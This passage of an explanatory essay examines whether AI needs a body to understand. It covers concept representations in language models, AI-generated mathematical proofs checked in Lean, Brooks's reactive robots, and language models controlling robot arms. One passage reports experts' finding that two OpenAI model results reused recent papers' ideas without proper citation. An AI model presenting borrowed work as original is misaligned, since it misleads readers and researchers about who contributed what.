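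The researchers used a reverse dictionary task, in which they showed a model a few descriptions with the matching words, then asked it for the word that matched a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, gave the exact word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24. The researchers then treated the model's internal activity just before it answered as its representation of the concept, and compared these representations with human judgements.

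- On a standard set of word pairs, the similarities between representations had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings. An older method based on word contexts reached 0.46.
- The representations could be used to sort objects into categories such as food and animals with 91% accuracy.
- They predicted how people rate things on a particular feature, such as the speed of animals, with a correlation above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and feature.
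- They also predicted some of the brain activity of people looking at pictures of the objects, although the model had never processed a picture.

The model did less well at matching people's choices of the odd one out of three pictured objects. It agreed with them 52% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing and a ceiling of 68% set by how consistently people choose. It had most trouble when people's choices relied on colour or texture. When the researchers compared the model's representations with a map built from human judgements, they found the largest gaps in colour, followed by texture and shape. Blind and sighted adults' knowledge of animals also differed most on colour.

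These results conflict less with the ratings study than the titles suggest. A hammer is similar to a saw and different from a sandwich largely because of its kind and its use, which people write about constantly. Ratings of how strongly people experience a hammer through touch isolate the part of the concept that text covers worst. A model can get most of a concept's relations right and still be weak on its sensory side, and both groups found something like this.

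Xu, Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that models may not draw on these representations when they write ordinary text. In the reverse dictionary task, models are asked for a concept directly, so success shows only that they can produce the concept when asked.

The evidence is strongest against the version of the developmental claim that says a learner without senses could acquire no human-like concepts at all. It doesn't show that text is a good way to acquire them, and learning through a body may be efficient even if it isn't the only way. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that a model such as GPT-3 learns from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years, whereas a child can learn that a pan is hot by touching one.

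### What training on images adds

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. Xu, Peng and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely connected with sight, which included touch and ease of imagining. The strength of a scale's connection with sight accounted for 70% of the variation in this advantage, and for 26% of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM.

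This is what one would expect if the models had learned something from pictures. But GPT-4 was also newer and better than GPT-3.5 in many other ways, as the researchers recognise when they call the analysis a pilot. The same paper gives a further reason for doubt, reporting that DeepSeek-V3, which takes in only text, did about as well as GPT-4.

Researchers can isolate the effect of images by comparing a text model with a version of it trained further on pictures. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for knowledge of categories, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. The versions trained on pictures often did better on text questions that required this knowledge, but tests of the knowledge itself found no significant difference. Training on pictures seems to have helped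 the models apply knowledge they already had.

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) found even less benefit. On more than 1,700 questions about perception and the senses, models trained with images did not do significantly better than models trained without them. This counts against the view that language models need only visual input to complete their concepts. The result may also reflect how engineers train the models, since captioned pictures mostly teach a model to connect images with words it already has.

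However, a network can learn a lot from images alone. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) tested how well researchers could read the attributes of concepts from a network's internal activity. One network trained on unlabeled images did about as well as modern language models. Networks trained on both images and text did better than either. Images and text therefore seem to contribute partly different information, though current models don't always use both well.

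### Solving spatial and physical problems

Ratings and word lists show what a model associates with a thing, but the performance claim depends more on whether the model can solve problems that people solve using their senses and bodies.

Some of these problems can be described in words. In 2019 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues collected everyday physical questions with two possible answers. One asks how to separate an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle. The right answer is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and stop squeezing, so that suction lifts the yolk. The wrong answer is to keep pushing. People got 95% right, while the best models of the time got about 75%. By 2021 a model trained only on text had reached 90%, so most of the original gap didn't come from a permanent limit on what text can teach. But the questions came from written instructions, and answering them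 correctly doesn't show whether a model could judge how hard to squeeze.

Spatial problems have been harder, and pictures have not always helped. In 2024 Jiayu Wang and colleagues gave models problems about mazes, maps and grids as text, pictures or both. Models that could process images often did worse than comparable text-only models, and they relied less on the picture when the text contained enough information. Another group asked models questions about videos of rooms, such as how far the stove is from the table. People scored 79%, more than 30 percentage points above the best model.

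In 2025 some of the researchers who made the room test trained a model on about 590,000 spatial questions and answers, and its score on the test rose by about 30 points. It still did poorly when it had to keep track of objects through very long videos. Because the model improved after watching more rooms, without moving through any, its earlier failure came at least partly from its training. These results therefore support the performance claim only for particular models at a particular time.

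Video can also teach simple expectations about how objects behave. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported on a network that learned from ordinary videos by predicting an abstract summary of hidden parts rather than their exact pixels. They showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen drops. Psychologists use similar scenes with babies, who look longer at the impossible event. The researchers measured how far each clip departed from the network's prediction, and on one standard set the impossible clip departed further in 98% of pairs. Language models that could process video did not do much better than guessing.

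This network learned that objects continue to exist when they are out of view, although it had never pushed, dropped or picked up anything. If the developmental claim is that this expectation requires both sensing and acting, it is wrong. But the network had a form of sight, so it doesn't show that a mind could learn physics without senses. Harder scenes that Meta published later in 2025 also show the result's limits. People judged them almost perfectly, but most of the models tested did no better than chance, including on whether a hidden object was still there.

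## Mathematics: bodily metaphors and machine proofs

Mathematics looks like the hardest case for the view that understanding needs a body. Numbers can't be touched, and Chalmers chose arithmetic as something a mind without senses could think about. But in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), the linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez argued that even mathematics grows out of bodily experience. They held that babies have a little arithmetic from the start, such as telling two things from three at a glance, and that people build the rest by metaphor. They used "metaphor" to mean a systematic mapping that lets people reason about one subject using what they know about another.

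### Numbers as collections of objects

A child who gathers marbles or gives some away also notices how many there are. Lakoff and Núñez thought that this repeated experience connects the two subjects in her mind:

| Collections of objects | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| A collection | A number |
| The smallest collection | One |
| A bigger collection | A greater number |
| Putting two collections together | Addition |
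| Taking a smaller collection out of a larger one | Subtraction |

Facts about objects then become laws of arithmetic. Tipping three marbles into a bag of five gives the same total as tipping five into a bag of three, so 3 + 5 = 5 + 3. People have to extend the metaphor to include zero, because an empty bag doesn't contain a collection in the ordinary sense. It fails for negative numbers, since nobody can take five marbles out of a bag of three. For those, people use another metaphor, in which numbers are places along a path and −2 is two steps behind the start.

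Lakoff and Núñez called these grounding metaphors because they connect mathematics with bodily experience. They also described linking metaphors, which connect one part of mathematics with another, as when a geometer represents a circle with an equation.

### Infinity as a process with an end

Counting never finishes, yet mathematicians treat the set of all whole numbers as a finished thing. Lakoff and Núñez explained this with what they called the Basic Metaphor of Infinity. People know processes that repeat and then end, such as climbing a flight of stairs, and they transfer the ending to a process that has none. Counting produces the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and the metaphor adds a final result that comes after all of them, the set of all whole numbers.

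The metaphor doesn't determine which features of the steps carry over to the final result. Each set in the list has a largest member, but the set of all whole numbers does not. Lakoff and Núñez discuss a stranger puzzle, which starts with a semicircle drawn on a line one metre long. The curve is π/2 metres long, or about 1.57. It is replaced with two semicircles half as wide, then four a quarter as wide, and so on. The total length stays the same, because each step doubles the number of semicircles and halves the length of each. But the semicircles also get lower, so the curve approaches the line, which is only one metre long. The final result therefore seems to have two lengths.

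Mathematicians avoid the contradiction with an exact definition. A sequence has the limit L if, for any margin you choose, all its terms after some point are within that margin of L. The sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999… has the limit 1. With a margin of 0.0005, every term from the fourth onwards is close enough. The definition involves no final step. By this definition, the curves in the puzzle approach the line, but their lengths do not approach its length. Lakoff and Núñez replied that such definitions rest on further metaphors, but a reader can apply this one correctly without knowing those metaphors.

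### Objections from mathematicians and psychologists

Mathematicians who reviewed the book often liked its account of how people learn, but complained of mathematical errors. Joseph Auslander said he found it hard to imagine a metaphor for a real number raised to a complex power. That was a little unfair, since the book ends with a long analysis of one such case, e^(πi) = −1. A better objection is that the meaning of a theorem doesn't seem to depend on the reader's metaphor. Two people can check each other's sums even if one pictures numbers as marbles and the other as steps along a path.

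In 1996 the psychologist Gregory Murphy had already objected to Lakoff's general theory of metaphor, arguing that how people talk is weak evidence of how they think. In 2008 Lance Rips, Amber Bloomfield and Jennifer Asmuth questioned whether experience with a few objects could lead a child to the whole numbers. The child would have to work out that every number has exactly one next number and that the series never stops or loops back, which a few objects cannot show. They proposed that children instead construct an abstract scheme for the whole series.

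These objections count against the view that bodily metaphor supplies the content of mathematics, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that handling objects helps people start learning it.

### Number in the brain and in people born blind

In a 2016 study, Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians as they judged whether advanced mathematical statements were true. The task activated areas on both sides of the brain that also respond to simple numbers, but produced little activity in language areas. Amalric and her colleagues later found the same network in three blind mathematicians, one of them blind from birth. Marina Bedny's group reported similar results for ordinary sums. Harder equations produced more activity in a parietal region in both blind and sighted people, but in blind people parts of the visual cortex also responded.

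Blind people's bodies seem to affect how they place numbers in space. Most people in Western countries answer faster with the left hand for small numbers and with the right for large ones. Virginie Crollen and colleagues asked people to cross their hands while comparing numbers. Sighted people still associated small numbers with the left side of space, while people blind from early life associated them with the left hand. Crollen's group also found that blind children count on their fingers less than sighted children but count about as accurately.

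So a person can learn mathematics without sight. This doesn't refute Lakoff and Núñez, because everyone in these studies had handled objects and moved about.

### From set problems to open ones

Language models learn mathematics without handling objects, so they are a useful test of how much handling matters. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The most difficult would take a specialist several days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest group, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, or 6.25% according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

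The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Even if a perfect solver had been marked wrong on all 19 flawed problems, it would have scored 62% on the old version, so the flaws can't explain a score of 5%.

Those problems had known answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on unsolved problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of these problems, picked the 68 he thought most difficult and interesting from 652 that were still open. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its answers in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

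Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved five in all, for a total of more than $220,000. These figures may understate what the models can do, because a model that finds a proof must also translate it into Lean within its budget. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by any source, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

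Many of those came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers one problem, the model answered about 9% of the problems it was given.

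Mathematicians are still checking the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated one argument and two papers that depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the list of problems its model failed to solve.

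### What a checked proof establishes

Lean can confirm that 2 + 2 = 4 without any marbles. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 2 is S(1) and 1 is S(0). Two rules define addition:

a + 0 = a

a + S(b) = S(a + b)

The proof applies them one step at a time:

2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

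The largest proof of this kind so far appeared on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, specifies where a certain function equals zero, which determines how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof.

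A week earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had listed four questions to ask about any such code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them: whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Computers can help with the last three, but a person has to judge the first. Lean's library already contained a statement of the hypothesis. The certificate covers only that statement, not the more general one Alpöge also claimed.

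A machine-checked proof can also verify a different argument from the one people read. In September OpenAI published a paper with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper.

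Even a perfect certificate establishes only that a theorem is true. If understanding includes being able to say what would happen if things were different, a mathematician who has only the certificate doesn't understand the theorem. She can't tell which assumption the result depends on, or whether it would still hold after a small change. The length of the code makes this hard to find out. An OpenAI model's proof about distances between points ran to 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep theorem that the paper could cite. At 40 lines a page, the formal proof is about 1,700 times as long. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) calls this ratio the de Bruijn factor.

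### What mathematicians say about the proofs

Opinions of the writing vary. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calling some of the October manuscripts AI slop and saying he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, found that the manuscripts he looked at had better citations of other people's work. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

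People can sometimes turn a machine proof into one they understand. Constantin Kogler, a young researcher in Princeton, and a colleague spent ten days working through and rewriting a proof that Astra had found. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own proof of the same conjecture hours before Kogler could post his, which he considers much better. Bañuelos also describes a declaration by more than twenty winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, who fear a rapid increase in solutions detached from human understanding. Terence Tao, another medallist, compares learning that a solution exists to hearing a film's ending before watching it, because nobody can then explore the problem in quite the same way.

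These complaints are about what the proofs do for people, so they are weak evidence about what happens inside the model. A system might find a proof by grasping how the parts of a problem fit together and still write it up badly, just as human experts have published unreadable proofs.

The evidence on originality is mixed. Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a finite set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that within days related techniques had solved other important problems. OpenAI announced ten more results in August, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly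 citing them. A reader who doesn't know those papers could easily mistake the borrowed ideas for new ones.

### Inheriting the results without the source

Even if Lakoff and Núñez are right that people got their mathematics from experience with marbles, paths and stairs, a machine might not have to get it the same way. Mathematicians have spent centuries writing definitions that readers can follow without sharing the writer's mental pictures, and the two rules for addition work whether or not anyone has ever collected objects. A network trained on these texts can therefore learn the results without the experience that first suggested them. Mathematics is easier to learn this way than a physical skill such as judging how hard to pull a stuck drawer.

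The performance claim is therefore false for proving theorems, including some that no person had proved. The developmental claim is also false if it says that anyone who acquires this ability must have handled things. Lakoff and Núñez could still defend a constitutive claim by saying that Astra works with the written products of human ideas and does not have the ideas, but even if that were true, it would not limit how many theorems Astra could prove.

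A defender of embodiment can reply that the machine then depends on human concepts. People with bodies invented numbers, limits and curves, and a machine that only recombines them would run short of new ideas once people stopped supplying them. This is a better argument than a prediction that machines will fail at proofs, and some of it is true. Every leading model was trained on a great deal of human mathematics, so no one has shown that a system could invent arithmetic from nothing.

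But the reply sets a higher standard for machines than for mathematicians, who also learn nearly all their concepts from other people. It also fits badly with Lakoff and Núñez's own theory that advanced mathematics grows largely through linking metaphors between branches. A machine that has learned two branches from texts has what it needs to connect them, and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture made such a connection.

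Finding a new connection is still a smaller achievement than creating a new concept. Around 1830 Évariste Galois introduced what we now call a group while studying which equations have solutions of a certain form. Later mathematicians found groups useful for describing crystals and particles, which he had not had in mind. Such reuse is the best sign that a concept is worth having, and it takes time. AlphaZero developed ideas about chess that grandmasters could learn from, but its programmers had supplied the rules of the game. The nearest example in mathematics is the techniques that spread after the disproof in May, though they show a new use for existing tools.

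The Riemann proof might provide a better one. Tao said in March 2026 that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. After a first look, he found that Alpöge's code draws on much of modern number theory, which suggests connections. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that the code is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains ideas that others can reuse. Alpöge had also guided Claude for months, so it would be hard to tell which of them came up with a new concept.

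Researchers could get a clearer answer by training a model without any text that uses groups and then giving it Galois's problem. Removing every such text would be difficult because groups now appear throughout mathematics. If the model came up with an equivalent concept and used it on other problems, it would have invented a concept that it could not have borrowed from its training data.

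## Robots and simulated worlds: what acting adds

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought AI researchers were wrong to start with subjects such as mathematics and chess. In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990) and other papers of the time, he pointed out that evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, and far less to get from insects to people. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and react to what it meets, so he set out to build artificial insects first.

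### Robots without a model of the world

Earlier robots worked in stages. Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, took a picture of the room, updated its description of it, made a plan and only then moved. If someone shifted a box while Shakey was planning, the plan could be useless.

Brooks replaced the stages with layers, each connecting sensors to motors on its own. His first such robot, Allen, had three. The bottom layer moved it away from anything too close, the middle one made it wander, and the top one picked a distant place and steered towards it. All three ran all the time, and a higher layer could override signals in a lower one. If a student stepped in front of Allen as it headed for a doorway, the bottom layer turned it aside without waiting for a new plan. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can look again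 doesn't need to store a description of its surroundings.

Herbert, a robot that Brooks's student Jonathan Connell built in the late 1980s, roamed the laboratory's offices collecting drinks cans. The parts of its program hardly communicated. The arm began to reach when the wheels had stopped turning, and the fingers closed when something broke a beam of light between them, so they would also close on a can that a person held out, though nobody had written a rule for that. Genghis, a six-legged robot from 1989, walked over rough ground using 57 small programs, none of which contained a description of walking. In 2002 iRobot, a company Brooks had co-founded, began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which also used simple reactions.

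The approach produced robots that worked well at the level of insects, but nothing like a general intelligence. Engineers had to design every layer by hand, and each new layer made it harder to predict how the layers would affect one another. The robots also had almost no memory. Herbert could not leave a half-full can on a desk for an owner who would be back in five minutes, because nothing it could sense at that moment indicated that the owner would return. The philosopher David Kirsh made this objection in 1991, arguing that much of what people do depends on things that are absent. Dreyfus objected that such robots could not learn that something new was relevant.

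In 1993 Brooks's group began work on Cog, a humanoid torso that they hoped would learn through interaction, as an infant does. It learned to reach for things and to follow a person's gaze, but it never came close to a child's understanding before the project ended about ten years later. Cog shows that a body and good reflexes are not enough for that kind of understanding. It is weak evidence about whether a body is necessary, because it had very little computing power by today's standards and its designers had no learning method that improved steadily with more data.

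### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation, which resembles Brooks's argument, is that animals have been improving at perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so we do these things without effort and don't notice how much computation they take. Abstract reasoning seems harder than it is because it is so recent that we are still bad at it.

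The order in which machines caught up with people doesn't fit this explanation well. Language is also recent, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov long before any program could hold a conversation. Sight is ancient, yet networks learned to recognise photographs in the 2010s, once researchers had collected millions of labelled examples. The amount of recorded data predicts both results better. People have written billions of pages and taken billions of photographs, but very few have recorded how hard they press on a sponge. If missing data explains why robots lag, the paradox is poor evidence that thinking depends on a body.

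### How a network turns an instruction into movement

Most recent attempts to fill the gap use a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. A company that adopts one is betting that a good model and a lot of data will work for movement as they did for text, according to *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #7*, a beginner's guide. Suppose the instruction is "put the plate in the sink":

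1. The network divides the camera image into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers. It does the same with the words of the instruction.
2. It calculates how strongly each of these lists should affect the others, as a language model does with the words of a text. The squares that show the plate then influence the result more than those that show the curtains.
3. It outputs the next few movements. For a simple arm, each consists of seven numbers: three for the hand's change of position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.
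4. The robot carries out these movements, takes a new picture and starts again.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, wrote its movements as if they were words. It divided the range of each number into 256 steps. If the hand can move up to 5 cm left or right at a time (an invented figure), then 2 cm to the right is step

255 × (2 + 5) / 10 ≈ 179

and the network predicts "179" just as it would predict the next word of a sentence.

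The company Physical Intelligence used a different method for π0, a model from 2024 that plans about a second of smooth movement at once. In a demonstration, the person controlling the robot may pass a cup on the left one day and on the right the next. A network that learned the average would drive the hand into the cup. π0 instead starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement in small steps, so different starting points can lead to different sides of the cup. During training, a program mixes a movement from a demonstration with noise:

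x = t × movement + (1 − t) × noise

The network receives x, t, the picture and the instruction, and learns to predict the movement minus the noise. For example, if the movement is 2 cm, the noise is −1 cm and t is 0.25, then x is −0.25 cm and the right prediction is 3 cm. Three quarters of the way from noise to movement remains, so adding 0.75 × 3 cm to x gives the 2 cm movement.

These networks usually learn from text and images first, and then from demonstrations by people operating robots by remote control. Google collected about 130,000 of these demonstrations over 17 months for RT-2 and its predecessor. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, about as many hours as a child is awake in her first two and a half years.

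### Unfamiliar homes and unfamiliar objects

A robot that can clear one table may fail at another, so the important tests take place in unfamiliar places. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence put its model π0.5 on two-armed wheeled robots and tested them in homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in sinks and clothes in laundry baskets, though not reliably. The researchers also varied the number of homes used for training. When trained on data from about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a version that had trained in that home.

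In November 2025 the company trained a later model, π*0.6, through practice. The robot tried tasks by itself, people corrected some of its mistakes, and the network learned which actions had brought the robot closer to finishing. On the hardest tasks this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failures. The robot then folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. At least for this skill, the robot learned something from its own attempts that it had not learned from people's demonstrations.

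Progress has since sped up. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks into an index. On five of them, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% by November. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, also reports a ninefold gain in "relative capability" over those three months. That figure compares systems with one another, so it doesn't mean that robots complete nine times as many tasks. Playground adds that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

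Language models now hold the top two places in the index, ahead of every network designed for robots, but they still do badly at much of what people do with their hands. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a test the company Artificial Analysis published in November 2026. Nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid, while a separate program kept it balanced. All nine steered it through a warehouse without moving any of the packages, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, could play a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. In every successful attempt to move a box to a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without using its fingers.

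### Brooks on touch

Several companies hope to train humanoid robots on videos of people doing housework or factory work. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argues that this will not make the robots' hands dexterous, however much investors spend. He has also called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2026).

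Brooks begins with how much people rely on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video records nothing of what they detect. In an experiment by the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson, a woman whose fingertips had been numbed took several times as long as usual to take a match from a box and light it, although she could see perfectly well. Brooks thinks engineers helped neural networks succeed with speech and images by putting the data into a suitable form, based on decades of work on how people hear and see. Nobody has done that work for touch, so it isn't clear what a robot should record, let alone how it should learn from the recordings.

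The numbed fingertips show that people need touch to be quick, but that doesn't settle whether robots do. In September 2025 Benjie Holson, who builds robots at the company Robust AI, published 15 household challenges, from opening a door with a round knob to using a key. He thought some would require a sense of force. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a robot from Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, including spreading peanut butter and washing windows, using cameras and no force sensors.

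The robot has no sense of touch, so its network infers force from the cameras on its wrists, which show how the rubber fingers and the object deform. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the cameras show the knife bending and the bread sinking. Schneider similarly used movement to make up for poor recognition by sight.

Holson's result refutes the claim that such tasks require touch sensors. It is weaker evidence against Brooks's own prediction, because the robot had simple grippers, not human-like hands, and learned from people operating it through each task hundreds of times, not from videos of people using their own hands. Holson doesn't know how a robot without touch could find keys in a pocket, out of a camera's view. He also told the magazine that a different table, lamp or sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take ten times as much data. Even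 so, he now thinks useful home robots are at least 6 years away; he used to say 15.

Some companies side with Brooks. RLWRLD, whose claims appear in *RLDX-1 beats Pi 0.5 and Groot 1.6 on SOTA dexterity benchmarks*, reports that the best available models consistently failed at pouring, turning an object within the hand and adjusting a grasp. It attributes these failures to a lack of contact-force data. RLWRLD has an interest in this diagnosis because it sells a model that uses such data, but the diagnosis is plausible, since the fingers often hide what matters from the camera in these tasks.

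An older experiment shows that even turning an object within the hand doesn't always require touch. In 2019 OpenAI trained a network to solve a Rubik's cube with one robot hand, using cameras and position sensors but no touch. The network practised only in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years, while a program kept changing the cube's size, the friction and the strength of the motors. It then controlled a real hand that it had never used. It succeeded in 60% of attempts on cubes that needed about 15 turns, and in 20% on the hardest ones. A person could learn to do this in weeks, so the network made up for poor information with far more practice. Still, the result counts against the view that a learner needs a physical body to acquire a physical skill.

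### Does knowledge from text and images carry over to action?

A program with no robot obviously can't put a plate in a sink, so the interesting question for the performance claim is whether a system that learned without a body can control one once connected to it.

Knowledge from text and images helps a robot a great deal in deciding what to do. In the RT-2 experiments, a network trained on robot data alone succeeded in 9% of tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. A network of the same size that had first learned from web text and images succeeded in 42%. RT-2 could also pick a rock as an improvised hammer, though no demonstration had involved hammering. Removing the web data from π0.5's training made the robot worse at handling new kinds of object.

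But the team behind RT-2 found that web data taught their robot no new movements, only new uses for those in the demonstrations. Researchers found a similar split between knowing what to do and doing it in tests on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra briefly had the best average score. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled to insert tubes into a rack. The best specialised robot models had the opposite pattern, and one of them would have ranked first if the set had included a few more tasks involving tubes and fewer involving numbers.

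Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, separated the two parts more carefully by changing how a language model was connected to the robot. When language models moved a simulated arm directly, a few centimetres or degrees at a time, they finished between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. They got much further when a vision-language-action model (the robot model) proposed each movement and the language model could accept or change it. But on familiar tasks, every pairing did worse than the robot model alone. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest language models, often overruled the robot model's correct proposals. On three new tasks that the robot model could never complete by itself, though, Mythos Preview solved a significant portion.

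Some of the failures were about space, not movement. Berman and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 steer a real four-legged robot through an office, with a cross marking the centre of its camera image. Claude saw a bin to the left of the cross, treated the way as clear, and walked the robot into the bin, dragging it along for a couple of metres. No model could get the robot once round the corridor, because the models misjudged when it had passed a corner. A compass improved navigation for every model. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks with the arm rose from 6% to 32% when it was given a cursor that showed which object the cursor was on and how far away that object was. So these models often had a workable plan but couldn't reliably tell where things were.

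These results date from July 2026, and newer models do better. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and got a good painting on the fifth attempt. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) reports that Astra and π0.5 together succeeded in 48% of trials on part of RoboDojo. Performance also depends on how the model is connected to the robot. Laurente-Ticong reports that when the company Robocurve let Astra change its speed and send several commands at once, it stood three bottles upright on a table in all 10 attempts, up from 5 out of 10. The typical time fell from nearly 17 minutes to 4, which is still very slow.

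A language model can also act by programming a robot, which draws on knowledge that is abundant in text. Backlist's *Anthropic’s Project Fetch* (2026) summarises a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog about 20 times faster than the best human team had a year earlier with help from an older model, though the dog still didn't fetch the ball.

The performance claim is therefore false for planning household tasks but still true, at the end of 2026, for much fine handling of objects. It was also true of navigation a few months ago, but adding a compass alone has since made it less true there.

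*Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), from a robotics group at Brown University, adapts its title from Brooks's *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. It argues that fluent language without a body is not intelligence, and compares language models to very sophisticated calculators for words. This is a claim about what intelligence is, so a painting of a bridge can't refute it. But the comparison is less helpful now that the same models can control a robot arm and paint, which we wouldn't expect of a calculator for words.

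### Does training on action improve anything else?

If bodily experience is the basis of understanding in general, a model that learns to act should also get better at problems that involve no movement. There is less evidence on this question, and it is mixed.

Training a model on robot data can damage abilities it already had. In 2025 Zhongyi Zhou and colleagues reported that vision-language-action models had lost much of their earlier ability to answer questions about images because the new training had overwritten it. Continuing to train on pictures and text largely prevented this. Neural networks commonly lose old abilities when they are trained on something new, so we can learn little from this result about action in particular.

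Other experiments found a benefit. In 2023 Jiannan Xiang and colleagues let a program carry out chores and explore at random in a simulated house, turned what happened into text, and trained small language models on it. The models improved by an average of 64% across 18 tasks, such as working out where an object was after someone carried it through several rooms. Most of these tasks resembled the training, though, and the models learned from text reports of actions, which a person could in principle have written.

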